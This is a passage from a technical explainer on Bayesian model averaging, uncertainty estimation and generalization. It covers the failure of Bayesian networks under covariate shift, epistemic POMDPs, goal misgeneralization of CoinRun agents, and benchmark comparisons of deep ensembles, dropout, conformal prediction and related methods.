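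More generally, if the correct hypothesis is a random draw from the posterior, no prediction has a lower expected surprise (in the −log₂ sense used earlier) than the model average. This holds for each input, however rare it was in training. For the tank under cloud with equal priors, the average has a surprise of 1 bit whichever rule is right, while a learner that has kept only one rule has a surprise of zero if that rule is right and infinity if it is wrong. But where the data fit both rules equally well, the guarantee depends on how good the prior is.

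Wilson and Izmailov caution that weight settings that compute nearly the same function add little to the average, so an approximation should cover settings that make different predictions. They also note that averaging assumes exactly one hypothesis is correct. If the truth is a combination of several, the average can get worse with more data, because the posterior concentrates on one of them.

MultiSWAG trains several networks, fits a Gaussian around each network's weights, and averages the predictions of 20 weight settings drawn from each Gaussian. A deep ensemble averages only one weight setting per network. The two methods were compared on CIFAR-10 photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. On heavily blurred images, MultiSWAG gave the correct labels clearly higher probability than the deep ensemble did, and results for other corruptions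 were similar. Averaging over more weight settings therefore seemed to make the networks more robust.

### Pixels that are always black

A year later, the same two researchers helped to show that a closer approximation to the full average can be much worse. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. A pixelated photograph of a dog, for example, still shows a dog. They cite a companion paper that used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the posterior of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network. The model average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP estimate on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but on the most heavily pixelated versions its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP estimate.

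Their explanation starts with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which the pixels near the border are black, with value 0, in every training image. Take a weight w that connects one of these pixels to a unit in the first hidden layer, and write W′ for all the other weights. The unit multiplies the pixel's value by w, which gives 0 for every training image, whatever w is. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on w:

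P(D | w, W′) = P(D | W′)

If the prior treats w as independent of the other weights, it factors into P(w) × P(W′). Putting both facts into Bayes' rule gives

P(w, W′ | D) = P(D | W′) × P(W′) × P(w) / P(D) = P(W′ | D) × P(w)

This proves the lemma. The posterior for w is exactly its prior, and adding more images with black borders will not change it. The MAP estimate maximises the same product, so it sets w to the value with the highest prior density, which is 0 for the usual Gaussian prior centred on zero.

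The two learners behave identically on w until the border lights up. Suppose 100 border pixels feed a hidden unit through independent weights with variance 1, and at test time noise or a bright background gives each pixel the value 1. The unit then receives the sum of 100 random weights. The variances add up to 100, so the standard deviation is 10. If the unit's normal signal is around 1 or 2, the border drowns it out. In the MAP network, all 100 weights are 0 and the border adds nothing. (In the MNIST experiments the Gaussian prior had variance 1/100, so the same 100 pixels would add a standard deviation of 1.)

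In a model that is linear in its weights, these random contributions cancel in the average because each sampled network has its own weights. Izmailov and colleagues show that the average and the MAP estimate then make the same prediction, and the extra variance only widens the error bars. This is how a Bayesian learner should treat an unfamiliar border. But a ReLU unit outputs 0 for negative inputs, so noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 gives the unit an average output of about 4. Later layers process that output as if it were information about the digit.

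Black pixels are the simplest case. If two neighbouring pixels had equal values in every training image, the data would determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, which would keep its prior distribution. Izmailov and colleagues prove the same result for any fixed linear relation among the inputs when the first-layer weights have independent Gaussian priors of equal variance. The result also covers convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, provided the relation holds within every patch that the filter covers. A convolutional Bayesian network performs well when a digit is shifted sideways, which leaves the patches much as they were, but performs badly when random noise breaks the relations.

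They checked the mechanism by adding noise to MNIST test images in chosen directions. Along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, noise damaged the model average but hardly affected the MAP estimate. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

### How much accuracy does the average lose?

Izmailov and colleagues compared the MAP estimate for a fully connected network on MNIST with two versions of the model average, one using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the other using mean-field variational inference. The latter is an approximation that takes less compute. It fits a separate Gaussian to each weight and ignores how the weights vary together.

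| Test images | MAP estimate | Average, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Average, mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |
| Outlines only | 68.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |

The more faithful average did worse than the cruder mean-field average on every corruption, and much worse under noise and changed brightness. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that mean-field inference avoids much of the problem by accident, because it ignores how weights vary together and so can't reproduce the prior in directions that combine several weights. Going from 100 to 1,200 samples raised accuracy on brightened images only from 22.3% to 23.4%, so too few samples do not explain the losses.

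Averaging also reduced accuracy under natural changes of data source. When convolutional networks trained on MNIST were tested on photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian networks were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than the MAP estimate. Very small training sets caused a similar problem because they leave many directions undetermined. With 50 MNIST images, the average scored 53.4% and the MAP estimate 66.4%, but with 1,000 images both scored about 90%.

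Averaging helped in one of their experiments that more closely resembles the tank story. They altered the MNIST training images so that ten pixels perfectly indicated the correct digit, then tested networks on images without this clue. A network could fit the training data by using the digit's shape, the ten pixels or some mixture. The MAP estimate of a convolutional network scored 48.6% on the test images, and the Bayesian average scored 64.3%. The gain was smaller for a fully connected network, from 88.7% to 90.8%. Izmailov and colleagues left a closer analysis of this case to future work, and one altered dataset can't establish a rule. But the result fits Wilson and Izmailov's argument that averaging hedges between plausible explanations of the data. This differs from the case of random weights on black pixels, which are compatible with the training data but don't help explain it.

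### Priors that depend on the data

If the prior supplies the noise, a different prior should reduce it. Izmailov and colleagues proposed one called EmpCov, short for empirical covariance, for the weights of the first layer. It is a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. The prior variance in any direction is therefore α times the variance of the training images in that direction, plus ε. For a pixel that is always black, only ε remains. With ε = 0.0001, the 100 border pixels in the earlier example would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 10. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

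EmpCov consistently improved results for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, and made both competitive with deep ensembles. It helped a convolutional network on MNIST less. Accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 32.7% to 58.3%, but results under fog and changed brightness stayed almost the same. Those two corruptions shift the average brightness of the image. Adding a constant to every pixel changes a filter's output by that constant times the sum of the filter's weights, so a second prior, SumFilter, pushes that sum toward zero. SumFilter substantially improved accuracy under fog and changed brightness, but not under Gaussian noise.

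Each prior therefore protects against the changes its designers had in mind. EmpCov also assumes that directions in which the training images vary a lot are the ones that matter, which is wrong when the variation comes from a misleading clue. In the experiment with ten telltale pixels, EmpCov lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the average still did worse than the MAP estimate.

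### Is Bayes' rule at fault?

The problem in these experiments was the prior, not Bayes' rule. Giving every pixel's weight the same independent Gaussian prior amounts to assuming that a mark in the corner is as likely to affect a digit's identity as a mark in the centre. Anyone who knows what digits are would reject that assumption, but training images with black corners provide no evidence against it. The posterior for the corner weights therefore stays the same as the prior, and those weights affect the averaged prediction when the corners of a new image aren't black.

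The MAP estimate does better because the same prior peaks at zero, and a weight of zero makes the network ignore a pixel. This advantage has little to do with evidence, since a prior that peaked at 1 would give a MAP network that confidently added up the border pixels. Izmailov and colleagues also trained ordinary networks without a penalty on large weights, so weights on black pixels stayed at their random starting values. Networks that started with smaller weights were more robust to most corruptions. If marks in the corner changed the correct answer, the MAP network would ignore them with full confidence, while the Bayesian network would at least be uncertain.

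The fault therefore lies in the prior, but this only partly defends Bayesian networks. Independent Gaussian priors are the default, and none of the other standard families that Izmailov and colleagues tried, including ones that allow occasional large weights, fully closed the gap with the MAP estimate. A designer must also find the bad assumption before it does damage, and accuracy on ordinary test images does not reveal it.

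The sampled networks disagree about a noisy image because the data left some weights undetermined, so the posterior reflects a gap in the evidence. But much of this disagreement is about whether corner pixels matter, in an image that a person can still read easily. For the small CIFAR-10 network, averaging gave the correct label a higher log probability overall than the MAP estimate did, but a lower one on severely pixelated images. A system could predict with the MAP estimate and use the posterior's disagreement only as a warning, although it would then flag many images it could have classified correctly.

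### When the environment is uncertain

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions, receives rewards, and learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions. A Bayesian agent can evaluate a policy by averaging the total reward it would earn under each hypothesis about the environment. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that this averaging can favour behaviour that looks wrong in every training environment.

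Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reading the map is the best policy there, and ordinary training will teach the robot to do that. In a new zoo, the robot may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is better, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

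The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything relevant to the next step. If the agent sees only part of the state, the task becomes a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. The zookeeper's map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot doesn't know how to read every new map, so the location is effectively hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. At the start of each episode, an environment is drawn from the posterior, and the agent acts in it until the episode ends. The agent can observe the current state but not which environment it is in.

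They prove that a policy's average reward in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected reward at test time if the true environment is drawn from the agent's prior. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP therefore also has the highest expected reward in the unknown environment. As with single predictions, this guarantee no longer holds if the prior is poor.

One of the proofs uses two environments, illustrated here with example numbers. The agent repeatedly chooses between "stay", which always earns 0 points, and "switch". Switching earns 1 point in environment A, which has a posterior probability of 95%, and loses 100 points in environment B, which has the remaining 5%.

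| Policy | Reward per step in A | Reward per step in B | Average over the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always switch | 1 | −100 | −4.05 |
| Choose at random | 0.5 | −50 | −2.03 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always switching is the best policy in the most probable environment, but on average it is worse than tossing a coin. This happens whenever the loss in B exceeds 19 points, and for any smaller probability of B, a large enough loss has the same effect. An agent trained only on its best guess about the environment has no reason to avoid this policy.

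Memory can change the calculation. If the agent can see and remember its reward, it can learn from one switch which environment it is in. It loses 4.05 points on average on that first step, then gains 0.95 on average on each later step, because it keeps switching in A and stops switching in B. The gains exceed the initial loss within six steps, so the experiment is worthwhile unless that first loss would be unacceptable.

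Ghosh and colleagues used pictures of clothing to test the value of adapting. An agent had to keep guessing a picture's label until it was right, and lost a point for each wrong guess, up to 20. They trained it on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method. It learned to give one fixed answer per picture, which was perfect in training. On a new picture, it either succeeded at once or repeated the same mistake until time ran out. A version that tried the labels in order from most to least probable performed equally well in training but better on new pictures.

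Suppose the posterior gives three labels probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. An agent that repeats the top guess loses 0.4 × 20, or 8 points on average. An agent that tries the labels from most to least probable loses 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2, or 0.5 points on average. Both agents have the same beliefs about the picture, but only the second changes its guess after an error.

### An ensemble of policies

Nobody can compute the full posterior over environments for a complex game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated it with LEEP. LEEP trains four policies, each on a different random resample of the training levels. Each policy learns to maximise reward on its own levels, with a penalty for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives each action, then rescales these values to sum to one. An action therefore stays available even if only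 one policy gives it a high probability.

They compared LEEP with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels automatically. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels from the full range. LEEP scored higher on new levels in three games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and about the same in the fourth, BigFish, where its results varied less between runs. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below that of the untrained policy, a decline that LEEP avoided.

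Plain averaging accounted for part of the gain. In Maze, a mixture of policies trained separately and without the penalty beat PPO but did not match LEEP. The experiments covered only four games and approximated the posterior with only four policies. The new levels also came from the same generator as the training levels, so the results show better use of limited data but do not test robustness to a changed environment.

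### The coin at the end of the level

The environment does change in an experiment with CoinRun, another Procgen game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

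"Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" assign the same reward at the same moment in every training level, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, as it was for "tank" and "sunny". A Bayesian learner that considered both goals would keep both. Ordinary training produced an agent that pursued only the right-hand end, and Langosco and colleagues suggest this was because running right was easier to learn.

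Later experiments largely confirmed this result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents again ran to the end and usually ignored a coin in the middle. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that got the coin in 59.1% of test levels. But a baseline that cycled randomly through three rightward moves got it in 55.5%, so an agent can collect many coins just by running into them.

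More varied training levels help because they separate the two goals. For a Bayesian learner with noise-free rewards, a single level with the coin elsewhere would be enough to tell them apart. Langosco and colleagues found that random coin positions in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the PPO agents' behaviour. In the replication, agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The amount of variety needed depends on the game. In a maze with cheese near the upper right corner as the reward, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

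Another candidate goal was reaching the wall at the end of the level, rather than simply moving right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But PPO also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The agent's actions and the critic's estimates therefore fit different explanations of the same rewards.

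The epistemic POMDP suggests that an agent that still considers both main goals possible should satisfy both if the detour is short enough. Suppose the coin is in the middle of a level and the posterior odds are 8 to 1 in favour of "reach the right-hand end". Running straight to the end and missing the coin scores 8.9 points on average. Picking up the coin and then running to the end scores 10 points whichever goal is correct, minus any points lost to the detour, so the detour is worthwhile if it loses less than 1.1 points. This works without the agent knowing which goal is correct, even if its prior strongly favours the wrong one.

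LEEP would not reliably produce this behaviour. It creates variety by resampling the training levels, and every resample of the original CoinRun levels has the coin at the right-hand end. Its four policies could all learn to run right, and their agreement would then hide the ambiguity. Even an agent that treated both goals as possible would have difficulty in a level where it could reach the coin or the end but not both. Unless it could ask which goal was intended, it would have to rely on its prior odds between the two, which the training levels had left unchanged.

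## How do ensembles and other uncertainty estimates compare?

The exact posterior of an ordinary neural network is impractical to compute, so every practical method substitutes something easier to compute. Many methods collect several weight settings that fit the training data and measure how much their predictions differ. This reveals an ambiguity only if the collection includes settings that resolve it differently. Other methods use a single network and estimate uncertainty from another quantity, such as the distance between a new input and the training data.

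*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) distinguishes the method that produces a set of predictions from the measure that summarises those predictions. The entropy decomposition is a measure, so it can't add back a hypothesis that the method left out.

### Approximating the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the reference method. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is the negative log of the posterior density. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, simulates its path, records where it ends up and repeats. Over a long enough run, the recorded positions follow the posterior distribution. This takes a lot of compute because each simulated path has many steps, and in the most faithful version every step uses the whole training set. A 2021 study sampled the posterior of ResNet-20 this way, which gave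 researchers a reference for checking methods that need less compute. Gillis and Trappenberg note that those methods often differ from it substantially. But even an accurate sample of the posterior reflects any flaws in the prior, as the always-black pixels showed.

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The designer picks a simple family of distributions over the weights, usually a separate Gaussian for each weight, and training searches for the member q closest to the posterior. The mismatch is usually measured by averaging log₂(q/posterior) over weight settings drawn from q. This measure penalises q for covering settings the posterior rules out, but hardly at all for omitting settings the posterior allows. Suppose the posterior has two equally probable, well-separated peaks, one for the "tank" rule and one for the "sunny" rule. A Gaussian that matches one peak exactly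 has twice the posterior's density there, so the mismatch is only log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A Gaussian wide enough to cover both peaks would put most of its probability on settings in between, which fit the data badly, and would usually have a far larger mismatch. Variational inference therefore tends to settle on one rule. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) adds that variational inference often underestimates uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data.

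A Laplace approximation has the same limitation because it fits one Gaussian around the MAP estimate. It takes little compute, but the popular last-layer version cannot represent uncertainty about which features matter.

Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. The Monte Carlo version also does this at prediction time, running the same input through the network perhaps 30 times and treating the spread of the predictions as uncertainty. But all the predictions come from parts of one trained network, and the designer's choice of dropout rate largely sets the spread. For example, suppose a unit receives the signal wx, and dropout removes it half the time and doubles it otherwise, which keeps the average unchanged. The signal is then either 0 or 2wx, so its standard deviation is |wx| no matter how many examples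 the network learned w from.

### Five networks with the same bias

A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Unlike a single Gaussian, an ensemble can cover several peaks of the posterior. But its members usually share an architecture, a training method and a dataset, which may bias them all towards the same rule.

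A model with two weights is enough to show this. Describe each photograph by its brightness, s, which is 3 in sunshine and −3 under cloud, and by t, which is 1 if there is a tank and −1 if not. The model computes the score w₁s + w₂t, and gradient descent on the squared error trains it to output 1 for tanks and −1 for empty woods. In the training photographs, every tank is in sunshine and every empty wood is under cloud, so the model fits them perfectly whenever

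3w₁ + w₂ = 1

The "sunny" rule (w₁ = 1/3, w₂ = 0) and the "tank" rule (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1) both satisfy this equation. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w₁ always moves three times as far as w₂. Starting from zero, the weights end at 0.3 and 0.1. For a tank under cloud, the score is 0.3 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, so the model outputs "no tank".

Suppose each member of the ensemble starts with different random values for both weights, drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. Training corrects only the part of these starting values that affects the training photographs. The members' scores for the cloudy tank then have a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.19. Only about one member in 80,000 would answer "tank", so the members of an ensemble of five will almost certainly all give the same wrong answer. Training each member on a different resample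 of the photographs would not help, for the same reason that LEEP could miss the coin. If the starting weights were ten times as large, about a third of the members would answer "tank".

Larger networks can show the same uniformity. In *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. A deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout both produced only classifiers that divided the plane roughly in half. The ensemble therefore showed no uncertainty in the upper left and lower right, although neither area contained training data.

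They blame common training habits, including small starting weights and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Both steer training away from solutions with large weights, even when those solutions fit the data equally well. Designers also tend to choose settings by performance on held-out data similar to the training data. In a curve-fitting example, four methods gave almost the same uncertainty near the data but very different uncertainty elsewhere, so such a test could not distinguish them.

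### Is an ensemble an approximate posterior?

Wilson and Izmailov defended deep ensembles as an approximation to the Bayesian model average, because the members can cover several peaks of the posterior. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, likewise treats each member as a sample from the distribution of networks that training can produce. He argues that mutual information is a useful measure of epistemic uncertainty as long as training on new data approximates Bayesian updating.

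In the two-weight model, an ensemble can match the Bayesian posterior exactly. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation τ on each weight and no label noise, the posterior is centred on the weights 0.3 and 0.1. It keeps the full prior spread τ in the one direction that doesn't affect predictions on the training photographs. An ensemble whose starting weights have standard deviation α has the same centre and a spread of α in that direction. If α equals τ, each member is an exact sample from the posterior.

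*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) bases its objection on cases where α, the spread of the starting weights, differs from τ, the spread of the prior. It shows that, for this kind of model, the ensemble's variance is then wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². If α is a tenth of τ, the ensemble gives a hundredth of the correct variance. The ratio can be arbitrarily large or small, and people rarely choose α, a training setting, to express a belief.

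*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that, under its assumptions, disagreement between ensemble members falls to zero as training continues if the training objective has a single best solution. This happens however many members there are, while the real epistemic uncertainty stays the same. Adding weight decay to the two-weight model gives it a single best solution, because the decay removes whatever the random start contributed. In the paper's example, the epistemic uncertainty is one bit minus the entropy of the label noise. With one label error in ten, this uncertainty is 0.53 bits, the value found earlier for the cloudy tank with equal priors.

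These are limiting cases. According to the same work, practical ensembles fall between them because people tune the starting weights and stop training early. A real ensemble's disagreement may still be useful despite the objection, but calling the ensemble a posterior assumes that its random starting weights resemble draws from prior beliefs someone would endorse. Designers usually choose the distribution of starting weights to make training stable, so there is little reason to expect this assumption to hold without checking.

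### Estimates from a single network

Distance-aware networks measure how far an input lies from the training data. This has a sound justification if the true function cannot change too quickly. Suppose no plausible function changes by more than k per unit of distance, and two functions f and g agree at a training input. At a new input a distance d away, each can have moved by at most kd from the shared value, so

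|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ 2kd

Far from the data, the upper limit on how much the functions can disagree is loose, but they may still agree. For example, a function that detects tanks and one that detects sunny weather give the same output for a picture of a tank on a sunny beach.

Distance between raw pixels doesn't measure similarity well, so most of these methods measure distance between a network's internal features. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) compares an input's features with a typical example of each class, while deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) estimates how dense the training data are around those features. A spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP) puts a Gaussian process on top of the features and limits how much each layer can stretch its inputs, so that distances between features still partly reflect differences between inputs. All of them fail if training has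 mapped different things to the same features, as happened with dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' experiment.

Evidential networks are trained to output a measure of their own uncertainty. Instead of one set of label probabilities, the network outputs a distribution over possible sets, usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number for each label. With two labels, (1, 1) represents high uncertainty about the probabilities, and (100, 100) represents high confidence that both are close to 50%. But the probability of any single label depends only on the ratio of the numbers, so it is 50% in both cases. If each training input has only one label, the labels cannot show which output is right. The reported confidence then depends on what else the designer puts into the training objective, and may have little to do with the amount of evidence in the training data.

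Conformal prediction takes another approach and replaces the single answer with a set of answers. It can be added to any classifier. The designer sets aside n labelled examples that the classifier did not train on and gives each a score, such as one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. To include the right answer 90% of the time with 99 such examples, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score does not exceed the threshold. In general, for a permitted error rate α (here 10%), the guarantee is

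P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

This requires no prior and doesn't assume that the classifier is accurate, but it does require exchangeability, which means that the set-aside examples and the new one are equally probable in any order. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it falls within the first 90 at least 90% of the time. A change in the inputs breaks this assumption. Suppose a classifier has learned the "sunny" rule, and all 99 set-aside photographs come from the original collection. Each correct label has probability 1 and a score of 0, so the threshold is 0. For a photograph of a tank under cloud, the prediction set then contains only "no tank" and omits the correct label.

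Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average over inputs. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, using images that several people had labelled, which gave an estimate of the true label probabilities. On microscope images of mouse bone, a standard conformal method included the correct label 90.0% of the time, but its sets reached the 90% target for only 74.2% of individual images. Another version reached it for 78.9%, but its sets were larger, averaging 1.82 labels instead of 1.46 out of a possible three.

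### Tests on standard tasks

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), by Ovadia and colleagues, was an influential early comparison of uncertainty estimates on shifted data. Kirsch cites it for the finding that deep ensembles beat more complicated Bayesian approximations on many tasks. De Mathelin and colleagues cite it as evidence that standard methods' predictions lack diversity on OOD inputs. These claims are compatible, since a method can outperform the others and still produce predictions that vary too little on OOD inputs.

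Raina and Schmah (2025) later tested whether Bayesian methods help most when data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, they trained ordinary and variational Bayesian networks on as few as 500 handwritten digits. They sampled 500 weight settings from each Bayesian posterior and tested whether the resulting scores could separate familiar images from four OOD collections. In a second experiment, they used 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and networks initialized with weights pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC over the four collections, calculated from their results.

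| Training data | Ordinary network, entropy | Bayesian network, total entropy | Bayesian network, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 digits | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 digits | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 digits | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 5,000 photographs, after pretraining | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The Bayesian networks did far better on digits, although a weak baseline may explain part of the gap at the smallest size. With 500 digits, the ordinary network classified 84.2% of test digits correctly and the Bayesian one 92.6%. On photographs, the Bayesian networks' total entropy did barely better than the ordinary network's entropy, and their mutual information did much worse. This may be because a prior built from a single pretrained network limits how much the sampled networks disagree, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. It also did not include a deep ensemble.

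Hofman and colleagues tested 23 methods, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their selective prediction test leaves out the cases where the network is most uncertain and measures its accuracy on the rest, averaged over all possible fractions left out. They also measured AUROC on "near" OOD images, which resemble the familiar classes, and "far" ones, such as close-ups of textures. The table shows some of their results, averaged over three runs.

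| Method | ImageNet, selective prediction | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD | CIFAR-10, near OOD | CIFAR-10, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
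| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| DDU (feature density) | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| SNGP (distance-aware) | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |

The deep ensemble beat the single network in every column, but often by a small margin. On near-OOD ImageNet images, it scored slightly below temperature scaling, which adjusts a single network's confidence with one extra number. The ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights, which may have made the ensemble's members more alike than usual. DDU did well on CIFAR-10 but scored well below the single network on near-OOD ImageNet images, so its reputation for matching ensembles with less compute does not hold on every dataset. Methods that represent uncertainty with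 credal sets had the best OOD scores on ImageNet, and evidential methods had the worst.

In a further test, the learner chose which examples to have labelled next, a task for which epistemic uncertainty should in theory be the best guide. On a synthetic dataset with five classes, the deep ensemble averaged 78.3% accuracy when it chose by epistemic uncertainty and 85.7% when it chose by total uncertainty. A single network with randomly chosen examples reached 87.5%. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble did better than a single network, but Hofman and colleagues attribute this mainly to its stronger predictions. They acknowledge that the problem may be poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty, not the principle of choosing examples by it.

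None of these tests directly measures whether a method retains two rival rules, but they do show how an ensemble performs when its members share most of their weights to save computation. Hofman and colleagues tested one such ensemble. It scored 0.994 for selective prediction on CIFAR-10, close to the full ensemble's 0.997, but its AUROC for OOD detection was 0.50, no better than chance.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a similar shortcut in a model that predicts a robot's movements. Training the members independently roughly halved the ensemble's overconfidence. Even so, at 100 steps ahead, only 15.31% of the independent ensemble's predictions fell within one reported standard deviation of the truth, rather than the expected 68.27%. Its error bars were therefore about a fifth of the proper width.

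Ensembles of networks that process graphs, such as a map of connected road sensors, have shown even less disagreement among their members. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that, in classification, the epistemic term rarely exceeded a tenth of its possible maximum. Under covariate shift, which increased errors, the ensemble improved the log-likelihood score by less than 3% over a single network. On one traffic dataset, a Gaussian process with much more epistemic uncertainty predicted better, which suggests that the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was too low there.

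If an ensemble ranks inputs sensibly but has error bars of the wrong size, recalibration may help. Temperature scaling raises or lowers all of its uncertainty together, which is wrong when the ensemble overstates one kind and understates the other. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, adjust the two kinds separately. If fₘ is the raw output of member m and f̄ is the average over members, they replace fₘ with

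[f̄ + c₂(fₘ − f̄)] / c₁

The number c₁ changes how confident each ensemble member is, and c₂ stretches or shrinks the differences between members. Both are chosen to maximise the likelihood of held-out labelled data. On text classification tasks, this method improved the log-likelihood score by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods, and an ensemble of five calibrated this way could beat a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50.

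This correction works only if the ensemble members disagree and held-out data show how much to scale their disagreement. The two-weight model meets neither condition on familiar photographs. Its members all give the same score to any sunny tank or cloudy wood, so every value of c₂ fits the held-out data equally well, though a value of 10 would change about a third of the answers for the cloudy tank.

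### Do larger networks disagree less?

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found less epistemic uncertainty in larger networks, even though a larger network can fit the same data in more ways, which might be expected to increase disagreement within its posterior. They trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks, varying the width of the layers and the number of training images, and repeated the experiment with Monte Carlo dropout. On handwritten digits, epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was unexpectedly low for large networks trained on few images, where theory suggests it should be highest. Accuracy did not suffer, so ordinary performance measures did not reveal the problem.

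The effect sometimes made OOD detection worse than chance. Large networks trained on few CIFAR-10 images were less uncertain about pictures of house numbers than about photographs like those they were trained on, which put the AUROC below 0.5. The same happened with small networks trained on many images, for which Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation.

Kirsch proposed that a large network already acts as an ensemble within itself. He began with explicit ensembles of ensembles. If each group contains many networks, its averaged prediction approaches the average over all possible networks, so the groups come to agree with one another even while the networks inside them disagree. The total epistemic uncertainty splits exactly into two parts:

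disagreement among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

Suppose each network in an ensemble averages the outputs of its internal components, and each component is equally likely to have learned the "tank" or the "sunny" rule. For a cloudy tank, the mutual information is 1 bit if each network has one component, 0.5 bits with two, about 0.22 with four, and only 0.007 with a hundred. The ensemble's prediction stays at 50% throughout, but the uncertainty missing from the mutual information is now counted as aleatoric, meaning due to chance. With a hundred components, a system that requests labels when mutual information is high would therefore not request one for the cloudy tank.

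In regression, each network may output only a number. There is then no aleatoric term to offset a fall in epistemic uncertainty, so the error bars shrink. Kirsch showed this with four points from a noisy sine wave and groups of up to 64 networks. He also divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of one to twelve. As the groups grew, mutual information on pictures of house numbers fell sharply, and detection of those pictures became modestly worse.

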